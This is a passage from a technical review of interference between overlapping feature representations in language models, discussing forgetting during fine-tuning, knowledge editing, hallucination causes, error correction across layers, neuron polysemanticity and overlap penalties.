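The researchers sorted simple factual questions by how reliably the model answered them. They asked the model each question 20 times, with different worked examples in the prompt. A fact counted as known if the model consistently got it right and as unknown if it never did. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, and tested it on known facts held out of training.

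In Qwen 2.5-1.5B, accuracy on these held-out facts reached 93% after one or two passes through the data, when the model had learned the question format. Accuracy then fell to 78% as the model learned the unknown facts. A copy trained only on known facts ended at 96%, so fine-tuning itself did not cause the loss. Two larger models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, ended 11 to 12 percentage points below copies trained only on known facts.

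Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations. Training on new facts might lead the model to give answers whether or not it has learned them. The model might be running out of storage, so that new facts replace old ones. Or new facts might interfere with old ones that have similar representations.

### Invented places

To tell these explanations apart, they taught Qwen 2.5-1.5B new facts that each stated which country a place is in, and varied only the place names. Some names combined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The researchers assigned each place a real country at random.

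The model learned every new fact in both conditions, even when there were a million. A million name-like places reduced accuracy on the held-out facts by 39 points, whereas identifiers reduced it by at most about 4 points at any scale.

The researchers then made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two pieces of each name-like place with pieces of identifiers. They taught the model 10,000 facts of each kind:

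| Invented names | Cosine with real cities | Loss on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Pieces of real names only | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The cosines come from the last layer of the model before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning did not create the differences between them. The kind of answer had little effect. When the researchers replaced the countries with invented names or random labels, a million name-like places still lowered the score by 38 to 41 points, and a million identifiers lowered it by about 4.

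The identifiers introduced just as many unknown facts, so they should have done as much damage if the model had simply learned to answer everything or had run short of storage.

### Similarity or lack of room?

The model stored a million facts about identifiers with little damage to the old facts, so it evidently had room for them. The damage depended instead on how closely the new entities resembled the old ones. This is overlap from similarity, one of the two reasons for overlap described at the start. "Bergadena" is close to "Milan" because it looks like the name of a city, and it would probably be close even in a model with plenty of dimensions.

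Kaplan and colleagues did not repeat the test with invented places on wider models, which would check the effect of width directly. In their main experiment, the two larger models, which are more than twice as wide as the small one, lost 11 to 12 points relative to training on known facts alone, while the small model lost 18. Extra width may have helped, but the larger models also differ from the small one in depth and in how much factual knowledge they store.

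Another explanation doesn't require interference. The spelling of a real place name often hints at its country, as with the many Polish towns that end in "-ów". The invented names reused such pieces with random countries, so training on a million of them taught the model that spelling doesn't indicate the country. Any model that generalises from its data might then do worse on real places, even if it had a separate dimension for every fact. Testing real places whose names give no hint of their country would help separate the two explanations, because interference should affect these places but unlearning the hints shouldn't.

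### How a new fact can damage an old one

Kaplan and colleagues explain the damage with a simple model of memory. Each subject x, such as Milan, has a vector kₓ called its key, and each answer y has an output direction u_y. The memory is a matrix W that adds up one term for every stored fact, and the score of answer y for subject x is

s_y(x) = u_yᵀWkₓ, where W = Σₓ u_answer(x) kₓᵀ

One training step on a new fact, with subject j and answer a, adds roughly η(u_a − ū)kⱼᵀ to W. Here η is the learning rate and ū is the average output direction under the model's current prediction. For an old subject h, the score of answer y therefore changes by

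η · u_y·(u_a − ū) · (kⱼ·k_h)

The last factor is the overlap between the two subjects. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece pushes the answer for Milan toward Greece in proportion to that overlap. This is another form of the readout formula from the beginning. An input about Milan partly matches Bergadena, so the memory adds part of Bergadena's answer to the output.

A single push is too small to matter, but the pushes from M new facts accumulate. Kaplan and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, the variance of the total push is at most proportional to M times the mean squared overlap. The model loses a fact when the total push exceeds the right answer's lead over its nearest competitor. It should therefore lose more of the facts that it knew less securely, and it did. Accuracy fell by about 21 points on facts that it had got right only some of the time.

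The researchers say that their account predicts the order of the conditions but not the size of the losses, and a rough calculation supports that caution. The cosines in the table give a total squared overlap of about 1,000,000 × 0.45², or 200,000, for a million identifiers, but only about 5,000 for ten thousand name-like places. The identifiers should therefore have done far more damage than the places, but they did less than half as much. The formula can fit these results only if an identifier's effective overlap with a real city is less than a tenth of a name-like place's. That is possible if most of the raw cosine comes from a component that all activations share, as in the two-hop questions, where centring changed the result. Kaplan and colleagues don't report the overlaps without that component.

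The keys also moved, although the account treats them as fixed. The representations of held-out places drifted by a cosine distance of about 0.11 when the model learned name-like places and by about 0.05 when it learned identifiers. Some of the damage may therefore come from changes in how the model represents the old places, rather than from what it wrote into the memory.

### Learning new facts without losing old ones

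The proposed fix is self-distillation. The researchers train the model on known facts for one pass and save a copy. They then continue training on the mixture of known and unknown facts, penalizing the model when its output probabilities differ from the copy's. Accuracy on held-out facts ended at 91% instead of 78%, and the model still learned 93% of the new facts, compared with 95% under ordinary fine-tuning.

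Restricting changes to the weights worked much less well, and no such method got above 83% on the held-out facts while still learning the new ones. The penalty on outputs had its full effect even when it covered only the copy's 76 most likely tokens (words or word fragments) at each position, but it had no effect when it covered 76 random tokens instead. This fits the memory model, in which the damage consists of shifts between competing answers. But it is only modest evidence for interference, because keeping a model's answers from changing would also reduce forgetting from most other causes.

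If the model doesn't need to learn new facts, training only its attention layers is enough. Accuracy on held-out facts stayed at 93%, and the model learned just 1% of the new ones. (Kaplan and colleagues write in an appendix that training all of attention is not enough to prevent forgetting, which contradicts these figures.)

Both methods also helped on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and responses in which facts appear only incidentally. Standard fine-tuning lowered factual accuracy by 7.4 points from its peak, compared with 1.7 for self-distillation and 0.9 for attention-only training. The test had only 229 questions, so the two methods differed by about two questions.

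### Editing one person and changing another

*Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar argument about knowledge editing. Editing methods change a single fact by altering a weight matrix without further training. They work well for one edit, but after dozens or hundreds of edits the model deteriorates badly.

Hu and colleagues started from the same kind of memory. If an edit changes the stored value for key kᵢ by δ, the stored value for another key kⱼ changes by p(kᵢ, kⱼ)·δ, where

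p(kᵢ, kⱼ) = kᵢᵀC⁻¹kⱼ / kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ

and C describes how keys vary across ordinary text. The factor C⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which all keys vary a lot. When p is 0, the edit leaves the other fact alone, and when p is 1, the other fact changes by the same amount as the edited one.

They calculated p for all pairs among 128 facts in 11 models. Most values were close to zero and a few were large, with more concentration around zero in larger models. When they repeatedly edited GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, its confidence in unrelated facts gradually declined until it forgot them. They concluded that superposition is "the fundamental reason" why repeated editing fails.

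Their most striking example is a pair of Russians, the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky, for whom p is 1.00 in the first layer of GPT-J. Hu and colleagues write that editing Mayakovsky's native language to French in that layer makes the model give French for Bukovsky too. They report the overlap but not the edited model's answers.

This example probably has little to do with superposition. Each key comes from the last token of the name, and both names end in "ovsky". GPT-J runs its attention and MLP layers in parallel, so its first MLP receives only the current token. If the last tokens are identical, so are the keys, and extra dimensions wouldn't separate them. The other pairs that score 1.00 also have matching endings, including the French names Trabaud and Rambaud, and "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1". The next highest value in that layer is only 0.13. In the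 three GPT-2 models, where attention comes first and can bring in the rest of the name, p for the two Vladimirs is between 0.87 and 0.98.

These pairs also complicate the finding that superposition declines with model size. Hu and colleagues measured superposition by kurtosis, which is high when a few extreme values account for much of the variance, and interpreted higher kurtosis as less superposition. In GPT-J's first layer, 14 of the 16,256 values between different facts are 1.00. If the rest were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.01, those 14 would raise the kurtosis from 3 to over 900. Typical overlaps probably shrink as models grow, but random keys would also overlap less in a wider layer.

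Later work on editing suggests a larger role for similarity. According to Kaplan and colleagues' summary, Nishi and colleagues (2025) found that editing an entity rearranges the representations around it and displaces nearby unedited entities. The damage from fine-tuning was similar, and it was worst when the new names resembled real ones.

### False associations learned from text

Training and editing both change the weights, but most hallucinations users encounter come from a model whose weights are fixed. These hallucinations have good explanations that don't involve crosstalk.

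One cause of false facts is that the model has learned a real but misleading pattern from its training text. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (Sun, Gai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a successful singer who was born in New York and whose name begins with "El". The intended answer is Elvis Crespo, but the model Olmo-7B may continue with Elton John, who was born in England. If the prompt adds that the singer never watched *The Lion King*, Elton John becomes even more likely, because text about Elton John often mentions the film's songs.

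They measure the association between a trigger s in the input and a phrase o in the output as

Ψ(o, s) = log [P(o given s) / P(o)]

If triggers act independently, their associations add up. When a true and a false answer are about equally common overall, the model gives the false one if its total association is larger.

Researchers searched each prompt for triggers, the tokens that most reliably reproduced the same false answer in other contexts. They kept half of the prompt's tokens and replaced the rest in several ways, including at random. The false answer still appeared in 43% of cases in Olmo-7B and 47% in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The best existing methods for finding influential tokens reached 28% and 20%.

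The researchers also used Olmo's public training text to check where the associations came from. They calculated how often documents containing a trigger also contained the false answer. This frequency had a correlation of 0.72 with how reliably the trigger reproduced the error.

In Sun and colleagues' theoretical model, the directions for different triggers are nearly orthogonal, so crosstalk between them is negligible. The model hallucinates because it has learned the statistics of its training text, and adding dimensions would not fix that.

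Interference should sometimes produce triggers that have no connection with the false answer in the training text. Such triggers may exist, since a correlation of 0.72 leaves about half of the variance unexplained. But some of that variance must be noise, because counting which phrases share a document is a crude measure of association. The most interesting triggers would reliably reproduce a false answer that almost never appears with them in the training text.

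### Rewarded guesses

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attribute hallucination to statistics and incentives. Some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can know them only if they appeared in its training data. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how much a sample has missed. The probability that the next observation will be new is roughly the share of observations in the sample that occur exactly once.

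Pretraining rewards a model for matching the probabilities of real text. A well-calibrated model must therefore give birthday statements it has never seen a total probability about equal to the share of birthday facts that appear only once in the training text. For each person, one date is right and 364 are wrong, so nearly all of this probability goes to false statements. If 20% of the birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof of this bound doesn't depend on the type of network, so it would also apply to one with no interference.

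Later training could teach the model to say that it doesn't know, but common tests discourage this. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, so guessing always has the higher expected score on those nine. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing raises the expected score only when confidence is above 90%. A later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), appeared in *Nature*.

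The statistical argument predicts errors on rare facts, and Kalai and colleagues note that large models seldom err on facts that come up often. Interference could damage well-known facts too. Rarity in the training text cannot explain why the model in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments forgot facts that it had consistently recalled correctly. Rewarded guessing doesn't explain the difference between name-like places and identifiers either.

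The two accounts can both be right. Kalai and colleagues list models that can't represent a distinction well as a separate source of error, and interference could be one reason for that. An incentive to guess might also explain why a model with a damaged memory gives a wrong country instead of declining to answer. Kaplan and colleagues measured only whether answers were correct, so we can't tell how often the model would have declined if training had encouraged it to.

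### Familiar names and the decision to answer

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question. It found features that make the model decline by default. When a name is familiar, "known entity" features suppress the default ones and the model answers. The model says basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but it declines to answer for the invented name Michael Batkin. When the researchers activated the known-entity features during the question about Batkin, the model claimed that he plays chess.

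The same failure can occur without any intervention. When the researchers asked the model for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he didn't write. His name was familiar enough to switch off the model's refusal, but the model lacked the information to answer correctly.

This failure can occur without crosstalk, because the known-entity features can respond correctly to a familiar name even when the model doesn't know a particular fact about the person. Crosstalk could still cause a similar failure with unfamiliar names if their directions overlap with those of familiar names and so raise the readout of the known-entity features. Kaplan and colleagues' invented places would be well suited to testing this. Before any fine-tuning, one could ask the model about places with different degrees of overlap and check whether it refuses less often as the overlap increases.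 The test would need separate controls for spelling, because a name might seem familiar just because it looks real.

### Competing features before a false answer

Other studies look inside the model for signs that it is about to hallucinate. *Ghost Tracks* (2026) follows SAE features from layer to layer. One feature tends to dominate before a correct answer, while several compete before a false one. A detector built on this pattern ranked a random hallucination above a random correct answer 90% of the time in Phi-2, 72% in GPT-2 Medium and 65% in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Chance would give 50%.

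The evidence is correlational, as the study acknowledges, and features would probably also compete in a model that hasn't learned the answer. If interference were the cause, the directions of the competing features should overlap more than those of equally plausible candidates that stay inactive.

Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, report a stronger relationship. They combine several interpretability tools to map the links between concepts that lead to an answer, then calculate the share of total link strength that supports the correct reading of the prompt. This share had a correlation of −0.863 with the hallucination rate. In one example, a prompt places the model at a concert with a bass, and the model says the bass is a fish.

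The correlation is less surprising than it looks, because a low share means that the links inside the model favour a wrong reading. That should lead to wrong answers regardless of what made those links strong. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the wrong answers to strong associations that overpower the context, which is closer to Sun and colleagues' explanation than to crosstalk. They acknowledge that they have not causally isolated the two kinds of link.

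*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) gives a theoretical argument that treats a model as an auction in which internal components compete to shape the answer. When all the components contest a fact they share, no way of combining them can meet four requirements at once: the answer must be truthful about the knowledge in the components, no more confident than they justify, informed by every relevant component, and the best available.

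None of this requires overlapping feature directions. Karpowicz warns that spreading knowledge over many components doesn't by itself make them compete, so researchers would have to check whether they do for each model and question. The result also concerns excess confidence, which can accompany a correct answer. In the version for transformers, the excess depends on how one divides the model into components, although the division doesn't affect the model's output.

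### Telling learned associations from crosstalk

A spurious association that a model learned from text can look exactly like one that crosstalk produced. Researchers can tell them apart only by comparing models or looking at the training data.

| Test | Learned from text | Crosstalk from lack of room |
|---|---|---|
| Do trigger and false answer occur together in training text? | More than by chance | No more than by chance |
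| Do models with different random starts make the same error? | Usually | Seldom |
| Does a wider model trained on the same text make the error? | Yes | Less often |
| Do more active, unrelated features make the error likelier? | Not especially | Yes |

Many real cases may not fit either column, because a network can store a learned association as an overlap, as with "December" and "Christmas". The overlap would then predict the error, but the association in the training text would still be the original cause. Removing the overlap might prevent the error, though the model would also lose any useful knowledge the overlap carried. The invented places may be an example, since the overlap between "Bergadena" and real cities reflects what the model has learned about place names.

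Researchers could use Olmo to separate the two causes, because Sun and colleagues have already linked its triggers to its training text. They could compare triggers that appear equally often alongside their false answers in that text and check whether the ones with more overlap cause more errors. They could then train small models of several widths on the same text, with several random starts for each width. If the extra errors changed with the random start and were rarer in wider models, crosstalk would be the most likely cause.

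## How trained networks suppress or make use of overlap

Most overlap between features doesn't lead to errors, as its weak link with wrong answers to two-hop questions suggested. Training may be part of the reason, since a network can learn to remove interference before it reaches the next layer, or to arrange its features so that interference helps. Networks may also mix unrelated features less than researchers used to think.

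### Cleaning up between layers

A network must also compute new features from the ones it stores. When a layer computes more features than it has neurons, this is called computation in superposition. Hänni et al. (2024) and Adler and Shavit (2024) developed theories of it. It is difficult because each layer receives interference from the previous layer as noise and adds more.

In the earlier example with 100,000 features and 2,000 dimensions, interference had a standard deviation of 0.10 and caused 0.03 false readings per input. If four such layers passed on their readouts unfiltered, and their errors were independent, the standard deviation would reach 0.20 and the last layer would make about 620 false readings per input. A threshold in every layer prevents this buildup by setting small readouts to zero.

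Hänni and colleagues argue that computation in superposition requires error correction that lets through changes along feature directions, which are probably signal, and suppresses changes along other directions, which are probably noise. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) was the first paper to test this prediction in language models.

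### Measuring error correction

Researchers gave Gemma-2-9B 30 text fragments, each five tokens long, and took the activation vector of the last token at an early layer. They rotated this vector toward a chosen direction without changing its length, measured how far the activations moved near the end of the model, and recorded the angle at which this movement passed a set threshold. Small rotations had almost no effect.

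One study estimated feature directions mainly from matched prompts. For example, the gender direction is the average difference between the model's activations on sentences such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The study then took pairs of these directions and compared the effect of each pure direction with that of mixtures of the two. If the model corrects errors feature by feature, a mixture should have less effect than a pure direction, because the mixture lines up only partly with each feature.

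To put a number on this, they assumed that the effect of a change v depends on

Σᵢ cᵢ|wᵢ·v|ᵖ

where cᵢ is the model's sensitivity to feature i. Suppose v is split evenly between two orthogonal features with equal sensitivity. Its projection onto each is 1/√2 of its length. With p = 2, the two squares add up to the same total as a change along one feature, so the mixture has the same effect as a pure direction. This is what one would expect without feature-specific correction, and a model that was linear between the two layers would also give exactly 2. With a larger p the mixture has less effect, and it has to be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large to match a pure direction. If p were infinite, each feature would have its own independent threshold and the mixture would have to be 41% larger.

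| Directions | Mean p (95% interval) | Median p | Extra size a mixture needs, from the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched prompts | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 2.30 | 4.6% |
| Search for the largest downstream effect | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 2.16 | 2.6% |
| Most active SAE features | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 2.19 | 3.1% |
| Directions of greatest variance | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 1.97 | −0.5% |
| Differences between unrelated prompts | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 2.02 | 0.3% |
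| Random | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 2.02 | 0.3% |

The fifth row is the strictest control because its directions differ from those in the first row only in having no concept in common. The result for matched prompts also held in five other models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. When the researchers gradually rotated the directions toward random ones, p fell from about 2.4 to 2.0.

The effect is consistent but small. An even mixture of two features needs to be only about 5% larger than a pure direction. Noise is spread over many more features, so correction would suppress it more strongly. If p stayed at 2.3 for larger mixtures, which the researchers did not test, a change spread evenly over 1,000 features would have to be about 57% larger than a pure direction.

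An exponent of exactly 2 could not protect features in superposition. The sum would then be a quadratic function of v with at most m independent directions of its own, so it could not make more than m directions stand out. For example, if three equally sensitive features lie at 120 degrees to each other in a plane, their squared projections add up to 1.5 whichever way v points, so no direction has more effect than any other.

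The true exponent is probably higher than 2.3. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested their method on a small network that removes noise from 4 to 16 times as many features as it has neurons. The exponent p was between 3 and 3.4 along the true feature directions, but between 2.3 and 2.6 along directions whose cosine similarity to the true ones was about 0.8. Directions estimated from prompts may well be that inaccurate, which would lower the measured exponent.

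The fit also ignores all features except the two in the pair, on the grounds that the others barely overlap with them. But many small overlaps can add up. With 100,000 equally sensitive features in 4,000 dimensions and p = 2.3, the other features would together contribute about eight times as much to the sum as the feature itself. They respond about equally to pure and mixed directions, which pulls the estimate toward 2. If the true exponent were 3, this method would give about 2.5.

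Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim say only that their results are consistent with language models correcting interference. The model might instead return any unusual activation to its normal range, without treating features separately. They also searched for new features by maximising the exponent p, but found directions with high p that didn't otherwise behave like features.

### Correction under attack

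Error correction would help explain why interference causes few errors on ordinary text, but it protects much less against an attacker. A threshold works because ordinary interference seldom reaches it. An attacker can combine many tiny changes to push a false readout over the threshold. Correction then makes the error worse, because a layer that restores noisy features to their proper strength will also strengthen the false feature, and later layers can't distinguish it from a real one.

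Correction can also remove a feature that is present but weak, because the layer filters features only by the size of their readouts. An attacker could exploit this by pushing a true feature's readout below the threshold.

Nobody has yet connected the exponent p to robustness. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did not attack their models or measure errors in the models' answers. The copies of GPT-2 that Elimadi trained with and without attacks would be good for testing the connection. If correction matters for robustness, p should be higher in the more robust copies.

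### Overlap that supports the right answer

Training doesn't push a network to remove interference that improves its answers. Prieto and colleagues studied this kind of interference in the networks that placed "December" near "Christmas". They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a large collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding very common ones such as prepositions, and used a list of ones and zeros to record which of them occurred in each block of 20 lines or paragraphs. The networks, which had the same design as Elhage and colleagues' networks, were trained to compress each list into far fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. The features are therefore known exactly, as in synthetic data, but they occur together as they do in real text.

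The simplest case is two words that always occur together. The network can represent both with the same vector of length 1/√2. The readout of each word is then half its own activation plus half the other word's. The two halves add up to the correct value of 1 when both words are present, so half of that value comes from interference.

Prieto and colleagues show that a linear network with m hidden dimensions can perfectly reconstruct any number of features, as long as their activations vary in no more than m independent ways. The interference in each readout is then a fixed share of the feature's own activation. Real text only approximately meets this condition, so some harmful interference remains. The ReLU and a negative bias remove much of it.

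Weight decay favours shared directions because it penalises the sum of the squared weights. Two words that share a direction have a sum of 1, while two separate directions of length one have a sum of 2. For n features in m dimensions, the sum is about n if the network keeps the features apart and relies on the ReLU to filter out interference, but m if it relies entirely on shared directions. With 10,000 words in 200 dimensions, sharing makes the sum 50 times smaller. This explains how width and weight decay affected the clusters of related words, such as verbs, names and sports.

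The directions for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order, because "January" appears more often with "February" and "December" than with "August". None of them was orthogonal to the others, yet a linear decoder recovered the months with 98% of their variance explained. If a passage mentions every month, their contributions to the readout of "Christmas" nearly cancel, so "Christmas" stays off.

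The network relied much more on context to reconstruct rarer words. It hardly reconstructed "Beatles" when that was the only active word, but it did far better in real passages because words that usually accompany "Beatles" raised its readout. Context improved the reconstruction in 81% of the test passages that contained the word. When similar words appeared without "Beatles", the ReLU and the bias suppressed the false positive.

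This arrangement can cause errors when words occur in unusual combinations. In the two-word example, if only one of the words is present, both get a readout of 0.5, so no threshold can separate the present word from the absent one. Prieto and colleagues note that interference matches the signal less well when the correlations in new data differ from those in training. A text about Christmas in an Australian summer might be harder for such a network than one about Christmas in December.

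These errors are spurious associations, but they come from the statistics of the training text as much as from a lack of dimensions. Adding dimensions would help only if the network used them to separate the words, and weight decay discourages that. Adding unusual combinations to the training data would address the problem more directly, because the shared directions would then no longer reduce the training loss. The evidence comes from networks that only reconstruct word lists and use the same weights to write and read features. Language models, by contrast, predict text and can read a feature along a different direction from the one they write it along.

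### How mixed are the neurons?

In an essay, Cammarata questions whether networks put unrelated features together at all. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" because they can have different meanings. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

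These figures depend on what counts as one function and on how many weak activations are included. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata attributes many responses that seem unrelated to how the neuron developed during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined unrelated features arbitrarily.

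Cammarata trained improved versions of the image model InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks made their categories broader, so that a single neuron covered many kinds of car, instead of combining unrelated things in one neuron. If other networks do the same, a shortage of neurons should mainly cause confusion between similar things, not the arbitrary errors that the superposition hypothesis predicts.

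Other researchers at Cammarata's company, Goodfire, followed up with more systematic measurements. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many groups of neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in these groups to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Using short descriptions of the neurons written by AI agents, another model could distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Most neurons had one dominant function, but some were genuinely polysemantic.

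The share of activations a model needs can be misleading because larger models have far more neurons. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models with the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons on each token and the largest needed 21.5%, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. In the model Tigges and colleagues studied, including the group of neurons that is always on raises the share needed under their rule from about 8% to 18%. None of these results test Cammarata's figure of 90%, which concerns what neurons mean, not how many are active.

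Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that only looks mixed. It responds to questions about both a password-cracking program and the author of a Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but the program is called John the Ripper, and the neuron adds "John" in both cases. A method based only on the inputs would call this neuron polysemantic, although its contribution is always the same.

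They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, which generally represent concepts related to the fact. A single false reading would therefore seldom be enough to cause a hallucination. If several neurons went wrong together, the cause would probably be something they have in common, such as a resemblance between two people, rather than arbitrary crosstalk.

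### Clean neurons in a crowded residual stream

If every neuron had exactly one meaning, there would be no arbitrary mixing inside a neuron, but the outputs of different neurons could still interfere with each other. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron as writing to the residual stream by adding one fixed vector multiplied by its activation. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons across 32 layers, but its residual stream has only 4,096 dimensions. By the averaging argument behind the Welch bound, the typical overlap between the neurons' output vectors is at least about 0.016.

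The number of active neurons limits how this crosstalk can work. In the largest Gemma 3 model, 286,000 neurons per token write to a residual stream with 5,376 dimensions, or about 53 neurons per dimension. If each wrote a separate feature of equal strength in a random direction, the interference would have a standard deviation of about 7, and a signal of strength 1 would be lost in it. Since the model works, many of its neurons must instead contribute very little, write related features or cancel each other out. This is another reason to doubt error estimates that assume random directions and independent features.

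Linsefors has other reasons to expect superposition only in the residual stream. The residual stream has a greater need for compression, and a method for splitting a model's weights into components found fewer active MLP components than neurons. Linsefors also thinks correcting the errors from superposition in the neurons would probably not be worthwhile.

The exponent of 2.3 is consistent with this view. Suppose each neuron reads one feature from a crowded residual stream and doesn't respond to small readouts. Pure feature directions would then have more effect than mixtures, even though no neuron helps compute several unrelated features. The measurement supports some kind of filtering, but it can't show whether the computation itself happens in superposition.

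The connections between features may be a better place to look for harmful crosstalk than the features themselves. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) points out that even perfectly identified features have to interact through the narrow residual stream, which can create strong connections between unrelated features. The paper calls such connections interference weights if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic found many connections that went unused across millions of tokens because the two features they linked were never active together.

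An unused connection between two features causes no errors on ordinary text, however strong it is, so training creates little pressure to remove it. It could cause errors when an unusual prompt or an attack activates both features at once. Researchers could test this by writing prompts that activate pairs of features with strong unused connections, then comparing the error rate with the rate on prompts that activate equally unusual pairs with weak connections.

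Even a full list of these connections might not be enough to predict what happens when features combine. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained two steering vectors that each made a language model perform a different task. Adding them together made the model perform a third task unrelated to either. This shows that the effect of a combination can be quite different from the sum of the separate effects, which no calculation based only on pairwise overlaps would predict. The experiment doesn't show how often ordinary features behave this way, because Hewitt optimised the vectors to have this effect.

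## Attempts to reduce interference and what they did to reliability

If interference causes errors, a model with less interference should make fewer of them. Most attempts to reduce interference had other goals, such as making features easier to interpret or edit, so the evidence about their effect on errors is limited and often indirect.

### Penalising overlap

*Superposition Without Interference?* takes the most direct approach. The researchers started with an SAE that has 65,536 features for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model with 2,304 dimensions. They trained it on its usual reconstruction error plus a penalty on overlap:

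λ · Σᵢ<ⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. To save compute, they applied it to a random sample of 1,024 features at each step. They then froze the feature directions, inserted the SAE halfway through the model so that all information had to pass through it, and fine-tuned the model around it on maths problems.

Accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, did not change significantly at any of the three penalty strengths tested. At the strictest penalty, however, the sparse autoencoder used only about two-thirds as many features, and a maths test can't measure what other knowledge the model lost with them.

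To measure interference, the researchers swapped one feature for another while the model solved a problem. In a problem about Mike, for example, they replaced the feature for "Mike" with the feature for another man's name. The answer used the new name 62.2% of the time without a penalty and 74.9% of the time with the strictest penalty. They also measured recall, the share of the original answer that remained after the swap, using the longest series of tokens that appears in the same order in both answers. A swap without side effects should change only the name, so recall should be close to 1.

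| Penalty λ | Names | Animals | Locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.763 | 0.761 | 0.898 |
| 0.000001 | 0.746 | 0.793 | 0.894 |
| 0.00001 | 0.730 | 0.797 | 0.871 |
| 0.0001 | 0.773 | 0.819 | 0.894 |

Only the animal problems improved steadily. For names, the two weaker penalties made the side effects worse and the strictest one helped slightly. Locations showed no clear trend. The paper's main text reports a significant gain in recall on locations, but its tables show that gain on animals. A second measure compared which SAE features were active before and after the swap. The strictest penalty improved that measure in all three groups, but the weaker ones made it worse for names and locations.

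When the animals in the problems were swapped for others, the model with the strictest penalty solved 72.5% of the problems, compared with 62.8% for the model without a penalty. A different animal shouldn't change the arithmetic, so less overlap may have prevented some mistakes. But this set contains only 16 problems, and accuracy did not differ significantly when names were swapped.

The penalty can't make 65,536 directions orthogonal in 2,304 dimensions. By the averaging argument behind the Welch bound, their typical overlap is at least 0.02, and dropping a third of the features hardly lowers this limit. The penalty can remove only the overlap above this limit. Because it squares each overlap, one overlap of 0.4 counts as much as 400 overlaps of 0.02, so it probably acts mainly on strongly aligned pairs. The features in such pairs are often related in meaning, or are parts of one feature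 that the SAE has split. The method may therefore reduce overlap caused by similarity more than overlap caused by having too few dimensions.

The paper's theory makes the lack of change on GSM8K more informative. It assumes that the model reads each feature by plain projection, and it bounds the average output error after an edit by a multiple of

(n − 1) · μ · (kσ² + δ²)

where μ is the mean squared overlap, σ² is the variance of an active feature and δ is the size of the edit. The term kσ² comes from ordinary interference and δ² from the edit. Lower overlap reduces the bound on both, so ordinary answers might have improved as well as edited ones. They didn't, which suggests that the model already filtered out most ordinary interference at this layer or that interference caused few of its maths errors. The researchers suggest testing whether the penalty also protects against adversarial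 examples.

### Features with one meaning each

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Interpretability*, tested whether classifiers are more robust when each of their features represents one concept. They began with two small synthetic networks, each with 20 dimensions for 40 properties, whose task was to identify the largest property. One network stored 20 properties without overlap, and the other stored more in superposition.

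The network with superposition did better on clean data. This is expected, because a network that stores half of the properties can identify the largest one little more than half of the time. The network without superposition did better when 90% of the training labels were wrong or when the researchers added random noise to the test inputs.

A similar pattern appeared in ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The experiment compared ordinary features with features from an SAE applied to the trained network, and with features from a training method that forbids negative activations, so that each neuron responds almost exclusively to one class. The table gives the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on each kind of feature.

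| Wrong training labels | Ordinary features | SAE features | Non-negative features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.8% | 66.2% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 56.4% | 59.7% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 34.4% | 45.9% | 48.1% |

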